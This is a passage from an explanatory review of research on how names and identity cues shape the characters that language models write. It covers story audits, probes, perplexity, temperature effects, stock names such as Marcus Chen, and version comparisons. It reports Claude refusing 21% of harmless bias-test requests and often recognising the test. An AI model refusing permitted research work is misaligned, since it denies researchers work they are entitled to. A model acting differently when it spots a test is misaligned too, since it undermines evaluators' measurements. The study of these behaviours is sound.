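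But McKenna and Tshuma give no counts. They describe patterns as "consistent" or "frequent" and illustrate them with quotations. In a newspaper article for Daily Maverick, they write that whenever a story named a university, it was the University of Cape Town, but their academic paper quotes the story in which Schalk goes to Stellenbosch. The paper gives Melukuthula and Mthokozisi as examples of Black men with absent fathers, while the article gives Melukuthula and Nomfundo, a woman's name. Without counts, it is unclear whether the pattern applies to all the Black characters or mainly to the men.

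The most striking comparison also appears to mix the two openings. Mthokozisi is making his bed, so his story almost certainly began with him getting out of bed. Schalk is about to celebrate with his family and thank his teachers, so his story must have begun with the certificate. Someone who has just finished school is likely to think about registration dates, whatever his ethnicity. A fair comparison would use the same opening for both characters.

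Similarly, the contrast between Nompilo's feelings and Schalk's plans could reflect ethnicity, gender or both. The list has no clearly Afrikaner woman's name to help separate the two. Schalk also appears without a surname.

The two researchers interpreted the stories themselves, knowing which name went with each. They call their results suggestive rather than definitive. Close reading like this is a good way to find patterns that nobody had thought to count, but confirming them requires a different procedure. Someone could remove the names, shuffle the stories and have two coders who don't know the hypothesis record whether the protagonist has a plan, whether money is an obstacle and whether the father is alive. References to townships or isiZulu would still reveal some characters' backgrounds, but the coders would have to apply the same rule to every story.

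The existing stories might be enough to test whether ethnicity affects how often a story includes a plan. Suppose the coders found a plan in 18 of the 24 stories about Afrikaner men and in 8 of the 24 about Black men. If ethnicity had no effect, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming the stories are independent. This comparison wouldn't show whether it is wrong for a model to reflect South Africa's real inequality.

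### Who appears

A much larger study, *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024), reversed the usual test by leaving names out of the prompts and letting the models choose them. It collected 500,000 very short stories in 2023 from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, all now old models. The prompts covered 50 situations at school, at work and between friends, partners or siblings. For each situation, one prompt described people on an equal footing, such as a couple on a date, and the other put one person in charge, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. Each model answered each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times.

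The researchers estimated race from the characters' first names, using the names and self-reported race of 27.4 million Florida voters. They did not assign each name to one group. About 72% of the voters named Maria were Hispanic, so each Maria added 0.72 to the count of Hispanic characters and the rest to other groups. The estimated share of a group among n characters is

share of group = [P(group | name 1) + P(group | name 2) + … + P(group | name n)] ÷ n

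This method avoids treating every Maria as Hispanic, but it assumes that the models' characters have the same mix of backgrounds as the voters who share their names. About a quarter of the Sarahs in the voter data are not white. If the models portrayed every Sarah as white, the method would overstate how diverse the characters were.

Even so, the prompts without a power difference produced mostly white names. The estimated white share ranged from 71% to 84% depending on the model and type of situation, compared with 59% of the US population. No other group exceeded 13.2%.

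Fewer than 3% of the romantic stories were about couples other than a man and a woman. By contrast, newer models in the profile tests made most characters gay or bisexual when the prompt required an orientation. The models differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it supports the idea that a required field can bring out details that a model would rarely mention in a story.

These stories had slightly more female characters than expected from women's share of the population. Likewise, in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, ChatGPT used "she" in 22 of 40 stories about "a person" and "he" in 15.

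Stories about animals give a different result. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which a talking animal says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the prompt gave no hint of its gender. The researchers used the pronouns in 23,800 stories to determine the gender and compared the results with those of an earlier survey in which 1,327 people continued the river version:

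| Writers and setting | Masculine | Feminine | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all settings | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |
| Six models, river only | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

The models called the characters in the last column "it" or just repeated "the pig", and only two stories used "they" for a single animal, so these characters were not meaningfully non-binary. Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding gender hides a bias, because the characters who do have a gender are nearly all male. Only 513 of the 23,800 stories had a female animal. More than half of those animals were cats, and just eight of the 3,400 bears were female.

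The researchers say that models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal, but that figure compares the models' stories from all four settings with a survey of people about the river alone. In the river stories alone, the ratio is a little under five. The models also used "he" less often than people did in that setting, so the bias is clearest when neutral animals are left out. Of the remaining river characters, 92% of the models' were male, compared with 75% of the people's.

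The gender-neutral animals are hard to interpret, because "it" is an ordinary English pronoun for a bird and people also avoided gender in almost half of their stories. The survey respondents were readers of *The Pudding*, an online publication, and may not write like most people. But the results show that the share of women in stories about humans doesn't predict which gender a model will choose for a rabbit.

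### Who helps and who needs help

In Shieh and colleagues' stories, the names changed when one character had to help another. These are the numbers of characters with some of the names in the school stories, for all five models together:

| Name | No power difference | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
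| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

In 75,000 stories about a star student and a struggling one, about 18% of the struggling students were called Maria. The name was rare in the stories without a power difference. A test that only counted Hispanic characters would therefore have shown more of them in the stories with a struggling student, and its users might have seen this as an improvement.

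The researchers summarize such differences with a subordination ratio:

subordination ratio = share of the group in the weaker role ÷ share of the group in the stronger role

For the name Maria, this ratio is 13,580/364, or about 37. For John it is 0.57, because he was more often the star. Some ratios in the study are much larger, such as 1,308.6 for Hispanic male students in Claude 2.0's stories. Ratios in the thousands mean that the group hardly ever had the stronger role, but the counts are easier to interpret because a few stories can change such ratios a lot. If a model wrote 1,000 stories in which Juan struggled and one in which he was the star, the ratio would be 1,000, and three more stories with him as the star would reduce it to 250.

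The pattern has exceptions. Amari, a name mostly given to Black people, was nearly always a star student, and Priya was more often a star than a struggling student, but all of these star students came from PaLM 2. In stories about work, Priya had the weaker role 490 times and never the stronger one. The split was much less one-sided in stories about personal relationships, where Maria had the weaker role 2,439 times and the stronger one 1,561 times.

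The example stories contain details that the counts leave out. In one by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria, who has recently moved from Mexico and needs help in Spanish class, although Spanish is her first language. The story says she has trouble reading and writing Spanish but doesn't explain why. GPT-4's Ahmed is a student from Cairo who struggles with English and engineering, and PaLM 2's Priya is a new Indian employee who has to adjust to American work culture.

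The prompts may have encouraged this. They described the helper as American, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", and didn't give the other person's nationality. A model could have taken this as a hint that the other person was foreign. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examined nationality in the same stories. In stories with a power difference, characters with a stated link to a country other than the United States had the weaker role 8,919 times and the stronger role 145 times, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. But the prompt had already called the stronger character American, so another nationality would usually have to go to the weaker one. Italy accounted for 42% of the references to other countries in the stronger role, and nearly all of those characters taught somebody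 to cook Italian food.

To test the effect of the word "American", Nguyen and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4.1 Nano, write 292,500 stories, with the stronger character, the helper, coming from each of 195 countries in 1,500 stories. Only 172 stories gave the other character a different nationality. Of these, 21 had a helper from the United States and six had a helper from the Netherlands, the next highest country. This suggests that the model pairs American helpers with foreign characters who need help more often than it does helpers from elsewhere.

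The newer model put foreign characters in the weaker role less than half as often as the older one, in 21 of 1,500 stories (1.4%) compared with 3.6% of the 250,000 older stories that had such a role for them to fill. The small change in wording, from "American" to "from the United States", might have contributed to this difference. The researchers also conclude that the change of model had little effect, but they compare the 1.4% with 1.8%, which is the share of all 500,000 older stories, including the half that had no such role.

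Stories with a single main character can give protagonists of any nationality an active role. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) used GPT-4o mini to generate 50 stories for each of 236 countries (11,800 in total), with prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city and returns to her home town, where she organizes a community event that saves the town from decline. In a Ghanaian story, the young people are too busy with their phones, so the protagonist organizes a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. Norwegian stories follow a similar plot, but the protagonist usually meets forest spirits first.

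These protagonists all solve the problem, so measuring agency would show little difference between countries. The stereotypes are in the setting, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Israel and Palestine. Rettberg and Wigers argue that repeating one plot for every country is a bias, because it replaces different storytelling traditions with a standard story. They counted words across the whole collection but closely read only a few countries' stories, so the evidence for a shared plot is stronger for Norway and the United States than for most other countries.

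Local readers can find errors that outsiders miss. For *TALES* (2025), members of different Indian communities examined 540 stories about their cultures and marked more than 2,900 misrepresentations, an average of over five per story.

### What temperament they have

*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* compared stories ChatGPT wrote about a man, a woman, a non-binary person and "a person". The four prompts were about buying a car, going through college, applying for jobs and a person's experiences in general, and ChatGPT answered each version ten times.

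The study concludes that ChatGPT portrayed men as assertive and focused on their careers, women in terms of emotions and personal growth, and non-binary people as advocates for inclusion. The conclusion about non-binary people is the most convincing. Being misgendered came up as a challenge 13 times for non-binary characters, and even buying a car became a story about gender. One character, Jordan, liked a car because its versatility reflected "their fluid identity".

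The evidence on men and women is weaker. "Resilience" or "resilient" was the most common description for all four kinds of character, with 27 mentions for women, 21 for non-binary people, 16 for men and 14 for "a person". "Determination" came up 13 times for women and only 5 times for men, which doesn't fit the idea that the stories describe women by their feelings and men by their plans. Men's main challenges were unemployment and rejection emails, but women also faced rejection, and their most common challenge was a lack of money. Two of the four prompts were about college and job applications, so setbacks and determination were likely topics for any character. The researchers also chose which words to report after reading the stories, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

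A user can also state the character's personality. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, had six models write short texts, such as lesson plans and letters, as a working professional in India. The prompt gave the professional's job, gender and a high or low level of one of nine traits, such as agreeableness or psychopathy. Other prompts left out the personality, and some of those also left out the gender. In total, the models wrote 23,400 texts in English and Hindi.

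The researchers scored the texts using embeddings. They took about 200 words that stereotypes associate with men, such as "ambitious" and "assertive", and about as many that stereotypes associate with women, such as "nurturing" and "empathetic". They put the words into short sentences and averaged the embeddings for each gender. The score for a sentence in one of the texts is

score = similarity to the male average − similarity to the female average

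Each text received the score of its most extreme sentence in either direction. A sentence with a similarity of 0.45 to the male average and 0.35 to the female average would score 0.10 on the male side.

As expected, labeling the character a man raised the score and labeling the character a woman lowered it. But several personality traits changed the score more than the gender label did, including psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people), agreeableness and honesty-humility. All four moved it towards the male side. Hindi texts were more male-stereotyped than English texts to begin with, and personality affected them less.

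This doesn't mean that personality made the models more prejudiced, because the score measures how masculine the language is by traditional standards, not how stereotyped the character is. A prompt that requests a ruthless character should produce words about power and strategy, which the score counts as male. If a female character becomes more assertive, her score moves towards the male side, even though she fits the stereotype of women less well.

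A human check only partly resolves this. Three people compared 100 pairs of texts, one with an assigned personality and one without. They judged the text with a personality more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs. This supports the claim that adding a personality can increase stereotyping, but it doesn't test whether the score matched human judgments of individual texts.

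Kumar and colleagues did not use names, but their results apply to tests that do. If a prompt says that Kazuyo is ruthless, her behaviour mostly reflects that instruction, and any shyness the model associates with her name may not appear in the story. A tester who wants to know what temperament a model associates with a name should therefore leave personality out of the prompt.

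## Why a name changes the description

A name affects the job, religion and role in a story that a model gives a character because the model has learned which words tend to go with that name. Researchers have tested several of the steps between the training text and the description, though not always with names.

### From training text to output

A language model represents a name, or each token in it, as a list of numbers, and names that occur in similar sentences end up with similar numbers. A rare name can therefore pick up associations from more common ones. A model that has seldom encountered the name Kazuyo may treat it much like Kazuko and other Japanese women's names, so sentences about a Kazuko who performs tea ceremonies can also affect how the model describes a Kazuyo.

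The training text may also exaggerate what is distinctive about a group. English-language writers probably mention Japanese names more often in articles about Japanese culture than in articles about dentistry, although Japan has far more dentists than tea masters. A model that learns the text perfectly will learn this imbalance too.

A language model represents each word of a prompt as numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a word's numbers with information from the words before it. When the model reaches a field such as "occupation", the numbers there can therefore include information from the name. The last layer turns them into a probability for each possible next word.

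### Probabilities in 876,000 sentences

Before they collected any profiles, Siddique and colleagues measured the probabilities that seven models gave to descriptions of people with different names. They combined their 400 names with 730 descriptors, such as "good at math", in three sentence templates, which made 876,000 sentences. They then calculated the probabilities of these sentences without having the models write anything.

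Their measure was perplexity. For a sentence of m tokens, to which the model gives the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ) ÷ m]

The part in square brackets is the average of the penalty that training is designed to reduce, so a low perplexity means that the sentence is likely according to the model. If every token has a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

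A sentence about Emily will usually have a lower perplexity than the same sentence about Kazuyo, whatever the descriptor, because the name Emily is itself more likely. To correct for this, a tester can divide each score by the average for that group of names and multiply by the average for all names. Suppose the average perplexity is 40 for English women's names, 80 for Japanese women's names and 60 for all names, and that sentences with "shy" score 36 for the English names and 64 for the Japanese names. The English names have the lower raw score, but it is only 10% below their average, while the Japanese names' score is 20% below theirs, so "shy" is more strongly linked to the Japanese names. Rescaling gives 36 × 60/40 = 54 for the English names and 64 × 60/80 = 48 for the Japanese names, so the Japanese names now have the lower score.

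The formula printed in the paper has this fraction upside down, which would turn the scores into 24 and 85 and make the problem worse. It is probably a misprint, since the adjusted scores did better in the researchers' check. They took 44 stereotypes that people in an earlier survey had attached to four groups, and tested how often the group with the lowest score matched the survey. For Llama 3 8B, the two matched 50% of the time with the adjustment and 31.8% without it, compared with 25% for guessing.

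Siddique and colleagues then scored each descriptor for each of their 40 groups, and linked the two if the score was unusually low, using a 1% significance threshold. In Llama 3 8B, 147 of the 730 descriptors (20.1%) were linked to at least one group. "Terrorist" and "extremist" were linked to Arab men, "refugee" to Arab women, "macho" to Hispanic men, "good at math" and "quiet" to Chinese women, and "shy", "cute" and "always cleaning" to Japanese women.

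The total of 147 is weaker evidence than it looks, because each descriptor had 40 chances to pass the threshold. If names had no effect and the groups' scores were independent, at least one group would pass for 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33% of the descriptors, or about 240 of them. The pairings are more convincing, since chance is unlikely to match so many descriptors with the groups people stereotype that way. But the researchers selected these pairings from a longer list.

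The best evidence concerns religion. In Llama 3 8B's probabilities, "Jewish" was linked to Israeli names, "Hindu" to Indian names, "Shinto" to Japanese names and "Buddhist" to Thai names, for both women and men. The same words distinguished the same groups in the profiles that Llama 3 70B wrote. Only "Muslim" differed slightly. It was linked to Arab men in both tests, to Arab women only in the probabilities, and to Turkish men only in the profiles.

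Siddique and colleagues conclude that bias is consistent between a model's internal representations and what it writes. For religion the match is nearly perfect, even though the two tests used models of different sizes. The match is less clear for personality. For example, Llama 3 8B linked "shy" to Japanese women, while one of the larger model's distinguishing traits for them was "manipulative". Probabilities are also a model's output, so they don't show what happens in the layers that produce them.

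### What a probe can find inside a model

To examine those layers, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that they train on a model's internal numbers. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers in one layer when the model processes a text, a linear probe calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and predicts, say, "warm" if the score is above zero and "cold" if it is below. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b. If the probe is accurate on new texts, that layer contains information about warmth.

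In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) used probes to test whether models represent the warmth and competence of the people who write to them. They had three small models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) each write 274,830 messages to a chatbot as users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous". They then fed each model its own messages, recorded its internal numbers at every layer and trained probes to recover the traits from these numbers.

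The probes were right 80% to 90% of the time for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence, and they worked best around the middle layers or a little earlier. At most layers they did better than a classifier that only counted the words in the messages. When Deas and McKeown asked the models for their impression of the user, the answers were nearly always positive, so they matched the assigned traits only 48% to 57% of the time. A model can therefore contain information about a person that it doesn't give when asked.

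A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Deas and McKeown studied 2,000 real messages to chatbots and found that models hedged more when the probe rated the writer as less competent. But a confusing message could cause both the low rating and the hedging. A stronger test would change the model's internal numbers directly and check whether the reply changed.

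These experiments also tested writing style rather than names. When the same content appeared in African American Language instead of the English of white Americans, the probes gave it much lower scores for competence and slightly lower scores for warmth. This suggests that a cue to someone's group can shift a model's internal representation of the person. Testing whether a name alone does the same would require a probe trained on some names and tested on others, so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing names.

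### Extra reasoning for unexpected pairings

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of tokens in these steps roughly measures how much work a task takes. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) uses this count to adapt the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into categories. People tend to sort faster when the categories are paired in a familiar way.

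In the version for models, one prompt gives a rule, such as pairing men with "career" and women with "family", and asks which of the two categories "Steve" belongs to. Another prompt reverses the rule. The model can answer both correctly by following the rule, without any association of its own. Lee and Lai ran ten such tests with 20 wordings on five models, for 12,920 requests per model.

Four of the models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B, used more tokens in most tests when the rule went against the usual association. The increase averaged 53% for o3-mini. In one test, which used names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the four models used more tokens to pair Black names with pleasant words and white names with unpleasant ones than to do the opposite.

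In the tests on race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse pattern, using more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It behaved like the other models in three other tests, on flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, and young and old people. Lee and Lai think Claude's safety training is the likely cause of the reversal. Claude refused 21% of all requests, and 84% of its refusals came when the rule matched the stereotype. By contrast, o3-mini refused 6%, and 85% of its refusals came when the rule reversed the stereotype.

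Token counts can reflect things other than bias. All five models used more tokens to call flowers unpleasant and insects pleasant, so any unusual pairing prompts extra reasoning, even one that involves no prejudice. A model may also spend tokens on whether it should do the task. Lee and Lai left out refusals, which tend to be long, but when a model discusses the problem and then answers, that discussion still adds to the count. Claude's reasoning discussed the task's relevance to bias in 88% of cases, compared with under 4% for the other models whose reasoning was available.

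Claude also often recognized the test, using the abbreviation "IAT" 1,672 times. This can't explain the reversal, because most of those mentions came when the rule went against the stereotype, where Claude used fewer tokens. Lee and Lai analyzed the topics of the reasoning but could not find what caused the differences.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to a stereotyped answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning on reasoning lowered stereotyping scores on a word association test, but only in some cases. In the test, a model is given a list containing two kinds of word, such as career and family words, and labels each word with one of two groups or names. The score is the share of each kind labeled according to the stereotype, added together, minus 1. If a model gives Ben 7 of 8 career words and Julia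 6 of 8 family words, the score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. Labeling at random would give about zero.

### The same text under two names

A more direct test changes only the name in a text and has models judge the person described. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 211 short biographical texts and inserted names from a list of 200, with 40 each for Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. Nineteen models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person's character, abilities and prospects, producing about four million judgments between January and March 2026.

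These are some of the average differences from white names, in percentage points:

| Names | "Yes" more often | "Yes" less often |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Hireable (+3.1), gossipy (+1.9), aggressive (+1.2) | Self-disciplined (−6.0), warm (−2.3) |
| Asian | Intelligent (+4.3), creative (+2.6) | Sociable (−4.0), confident (−3.6) |
| Hispanic | Intelligent (+3.6), poor (+2.2) | Self-disciplined (−2.8), good communicator (−2.8) |
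| Arab | Hireable (+7.6), emotional (+1.9) | Self-disciplined (−2.6), warm (−2.4) |

Most of these follow familiar stereotypes. The exception is hiring, where every model favored Black and Arab names over white ones. Törnberg suggests that developers trained models not to discriminate in hiring, because that bias is the easiest to notice, and overcorrected, but left other associations in place.

The differences are small. A gap of 1.2 points means 12 more "yes" answers per 1,000 judgments, and only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Törnberg puts more weight on the models' agreement, since 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as more aggressive. If the models were independent and each was equally likely to rate them as more or less aggressive, at least 18 would agree on about one question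 in 13,000. But the models aren't independent, because they learned from similar text and judged the same names. A few names with unusual associations could have shifted all the models' ratings in the same direction.

The effects are probably small because the texts gave the models other information about each person, which a request for a character usually doesn't.

Törnberg's settings also make the effect sizes hard to interpret. He used a temperature of 0 where possible, so each judgment was the model's most likely answer. A name could therefore reverse an answer by raising the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51%, but a rise from 10% to 30% would leave the answer unchanged.

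### How 60% becomes 100%

Always choosing the most likely answer can turn a moderate association into a rule. Suppose 60% of people with one name have a trait, compared with 40% of people with another, and a model has learned both rates correctly. If the model samples according to its probabilities, about 60% of its characters with the first name and 40% of those with the second will have the trait. If it always picks the most likely option, all of the first group and none of the second will have it, which widens the difference from 20 percentage points to 100.

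Temperatures between 0 and 1 have an intermediate effect. With two options, the share of characters who have the trait is

p^(1/τ) ÷ [p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ)]

where p is the original probability and τ is the temperature:

| Temperature | First name | Second name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The exaggeration grows with each trait added to a profile. If five unrelated traits each apply to 60% of people with a given name, only 8% have all five (0.6⁵ = 0.078). A model that picks the most likely value for every field will give all five traits to every character with that name.

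Assistant training can have a similar effect even at a temperature of 1. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that people comparing responses tend to favor the ones the pretrained model considered more likely, even when the responses are equally correct. Developers usually reward responses that people prefer while keeping the model close to its pretrained version. In the standard mathematical treatment, this gives

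new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its pretrained version. If the reward includes a bonus for typical answers, equal to α times the logarithm of the old probability, the new probability is proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the power is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. The 60% trait then appears in 69% of characters before anyone changes the temperature.

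Assistants often write less varied text than the pretrained models they come from. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares the two using stories that begin "Once upon a time". The assistants' stories were much less varied, even when the prompt asked for several different stories at once, and larger assistants generally had less variety than smaller ones.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. The same training method reduced the variety of the models' output by different amounts depending on the data used. The loss was in the trained model itself and was not a side effect of writing out its reasoning.

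Models don't always reduce variety, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the text they are supposed to match. Less variety also doesn't always mean more stereotypes, because a model can settle on an unusual answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, made most of its Black women characters neurosurgeons.

### From a description to a person

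If a name makes a trait more likely, the trait should also make the name more likely. By Bayes' rule, if software developers are three times as common among people with a certain name as in the general population, that name is also three times as common among software developers as in the general population. A language model may not follow this rule exactly, because it calculates the two probabilities from different prompts, so testers have to check both how a name affects the traits a model describes and how a trait affects the names it chooses.

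In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no questions. They asked the models to describe a person who would answer that way, including the person's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. GPT-4o had produced the answers while simulating a group of students. The researchers then changed some of the answers so that every set had the highest score for psychoticism. Despite its name, this scale mostly measures traits such as hostility, impulsiveness and disregard for convention.

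| | GPT-4o, original answers | GPT-4o, highest psychoticism | GPT-3.5, original answers | GPT-3.5, highest psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 5% | 91% | 89% |
| Non-binary | 29% | 89% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| LGBTQ+ | 30% | 94% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Progressive | 35% | 98% | 16% | 39% |
| White | 99% | 90% | 89% | 90% |

GPT-4o turned nearly every character into a non-binary progressive when given a high psychoticism score. Amidei and colleagues worry that this treats minority identities as a sign of a disorder. The model may instead have linked disregard for convention with identities it treats as unconventional, but that is also a stereotype. GPT-3.5 barely changed any character's gender or orientation, so not all models make this association. The two models also produced very different people from identical answers, one mostly men and non-binary people and the other mostly women,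 and the answers alone can't justify both results.

Sentences can also influence which name a model picks. For *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 responses from five small models. Each prompt had a sentence with a blank, such as one about someone starting high school, and two first names that could fill it. The names differed either in gender or in the decade when they were popular (the 1980s or the 2010s).

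Some sentences give a fair reason to choose one name over another. A person celebrating a 45th birthday in 2026 was born around 1981, so a name from the 1980s fits better. The sentence about someone who had a fight with a spouse gives no such reason, yet it drew more women's names than the average sentence. One of the models was also more likely to choose an older-sounding name for a director in charge of ten teams.

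The order of the names mattered most. The odds of choosing the first name over the second were between 2.5 to 1 and 22 to 1, depending on the model. Bhetwal and colleagues randomized the order, so this doesn't invalidate the other results, but it suggests that the models often had little reason to prefer either name. Gender had the next largest effect, followed by age and popularity, and race had the smallest. The researchers conclude that all the models leaned towards white names, but in their own statistical analysis two of the five leaned slightly away from them.

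### Marcus Chen, software developer

The results are most extreme when a model invents the name. In the blog post *AI Names*, Voss describes asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each type of character. All 100 software developers were called Marcus Chen, the protagonist's wife was called Eleanor 80 times, and 31 of the spaceship pilots were called Kira Voss. The blogger had already noticed that Claude kept repeating a few names, including the surname Voss, and a post on Bluesky prompted the test.

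The plumbers' names were more varied but no less stereotyped. Of the 100 plumbers, 23 had the first name Mario, presumably because of the video game about a plumber, including 17 called Mario Castellano, the most common full name. Another 19 had the surname Kowalski. The names seem to come from fiction at least as much as from real plumbers.

Marcus Chen fits the stereotype of the Asian American who works in technology. The same stereotype appeared when GPT-4o mini made 92% of the characters labeled "Asian" software engineers. But whether Claude uses the name depends on the exact request. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave the same version of Claude 30 prompts for a single fictional expert, including a computer scientist and an AI researcher, and it never answered with Marcus Chen. When they asked for two experts, the name appeared in 10% of its responses.

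Other models have their own stock characters. Brzozowski and Chung found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so these differences probably come from later training or from the particular data each company chose.

Some characters do appear in stories by different companies' models, though. 404 Media reported that several chatbots, when asked only to tell a story, often write about a character named Elias Thorne, who may be a clockmaker, a lighthouse keeper or a librarian. According to Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named Elias Thorne?*, researchers at Cornell University studied about 20,000 stories by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and suggested that safety training might be involved.

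Chatbots' use of stock names may also reinforce itself. Brzozowski and Chung found 460 web addresses whose search listings included both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, on sites ranging from fiction to fake research institutes. If developers train new models on such pages, those models could learn from earlier chatbots' writing that people called Marcus Chen work in science and technology.

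## Differences between assistants and between versions

Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always named its fictional expert Aris Thorne, while Claude Sonnet 4 usually used the name Elena Vasquez, so the choice of model clearly affects the characters. It is harder to tell whether one assistant relies on stereotypes more than another, or whether a new version relies on them less than the version it replaces.

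### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives every assistant the same prompts and names, and collects enough answers to separate a real difference from chance. Journalists often collect too few answers, as Decrypt did. In *AI Bias Test*, Ticong (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity to invent a chief executive. Four of the characters were white or seemed to be, and Claude's was the daughter of Indonesian immigrants. This doesn't show that Claude is less biased, because even if all five assistants made 80% of their chief executives white, four out of five would be the most likely result, with a probability of 41%.

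Even a fairly large difference between models takes many descriptions to detect. If one model gives a stereotyped job to 40% of the characters with certain names and another gives one to 30%, a tester needs about 350 descriptions from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Comparisons between models should also use the same settings. Cao and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for every model because the GPT-5 models allowed no other value. Using each model's default setting is closer to what most people do, but the defaults may differ, and that could account for some of the difference in results.

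Testers should also give the exact version. "GPT-4" could mean any of several releases, whereas Cao and colleagues' label "mistral-medium-2505" identifies one. Developers' own figures for a model can also change with the version. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. It also says that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its test questions and grading methods change.

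Finally, a tester has to choose between the chat product and the bare model. A chat product adds hidden instructions, stored facts about the user and sometimes web search, all of which can change the answer. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI compared two ways of giving ChatGPT a user's name: custom instructions, where users describe themselves, and Memory, which saves facts from earlier chats. With GPT-4o mini, rates of harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as high with Memory as with custom instructions, a difference that a test of the bare model would have missed. The hidden message that accompanied the custom instructions said that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain some of the difference.

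### Twelve models and 120,000 profiles

Cao and colleagues designed their Persona Brainstorm Audit to track models across versions. They tested nine models from OpenAI and three from the French company Mistral. The prompt began "Brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" and requested eight fields: name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and top personal interest. They repeated the prompt until they had 10,000 different profiles from each model.

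They then paired each of the first four fields with each of the last four, which gives 16 pairings such as name and occupation. The score for a pairing is Cramér's V, adjusted for the size of the table so that 1 marks the threshold for a large effect. These are the results for OpenAI's main models, from oldest to newest, with the scores for each identity field averaged over its four pairings:

| Model | Name | Gender | Ethnicity | Sexual orientation | Mean of all 16 |
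|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.803 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.707 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.678 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.838 |
| GPT-5 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.950 |

The mean fell until GPT-4o, then rose, and GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-3.5. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o was too small to distinguish from chance, but both models scored significantly lower than GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

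Scores did not consistently rise or fall with model size either. GPT-5 nano (0.707) and Ministral-3B (0.699), the smallest GPT-5 and Mistral models, scored lowest in their families, but in the GPT-4.1 family the largest model scored lowest. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest score of all 12 models (0.969).

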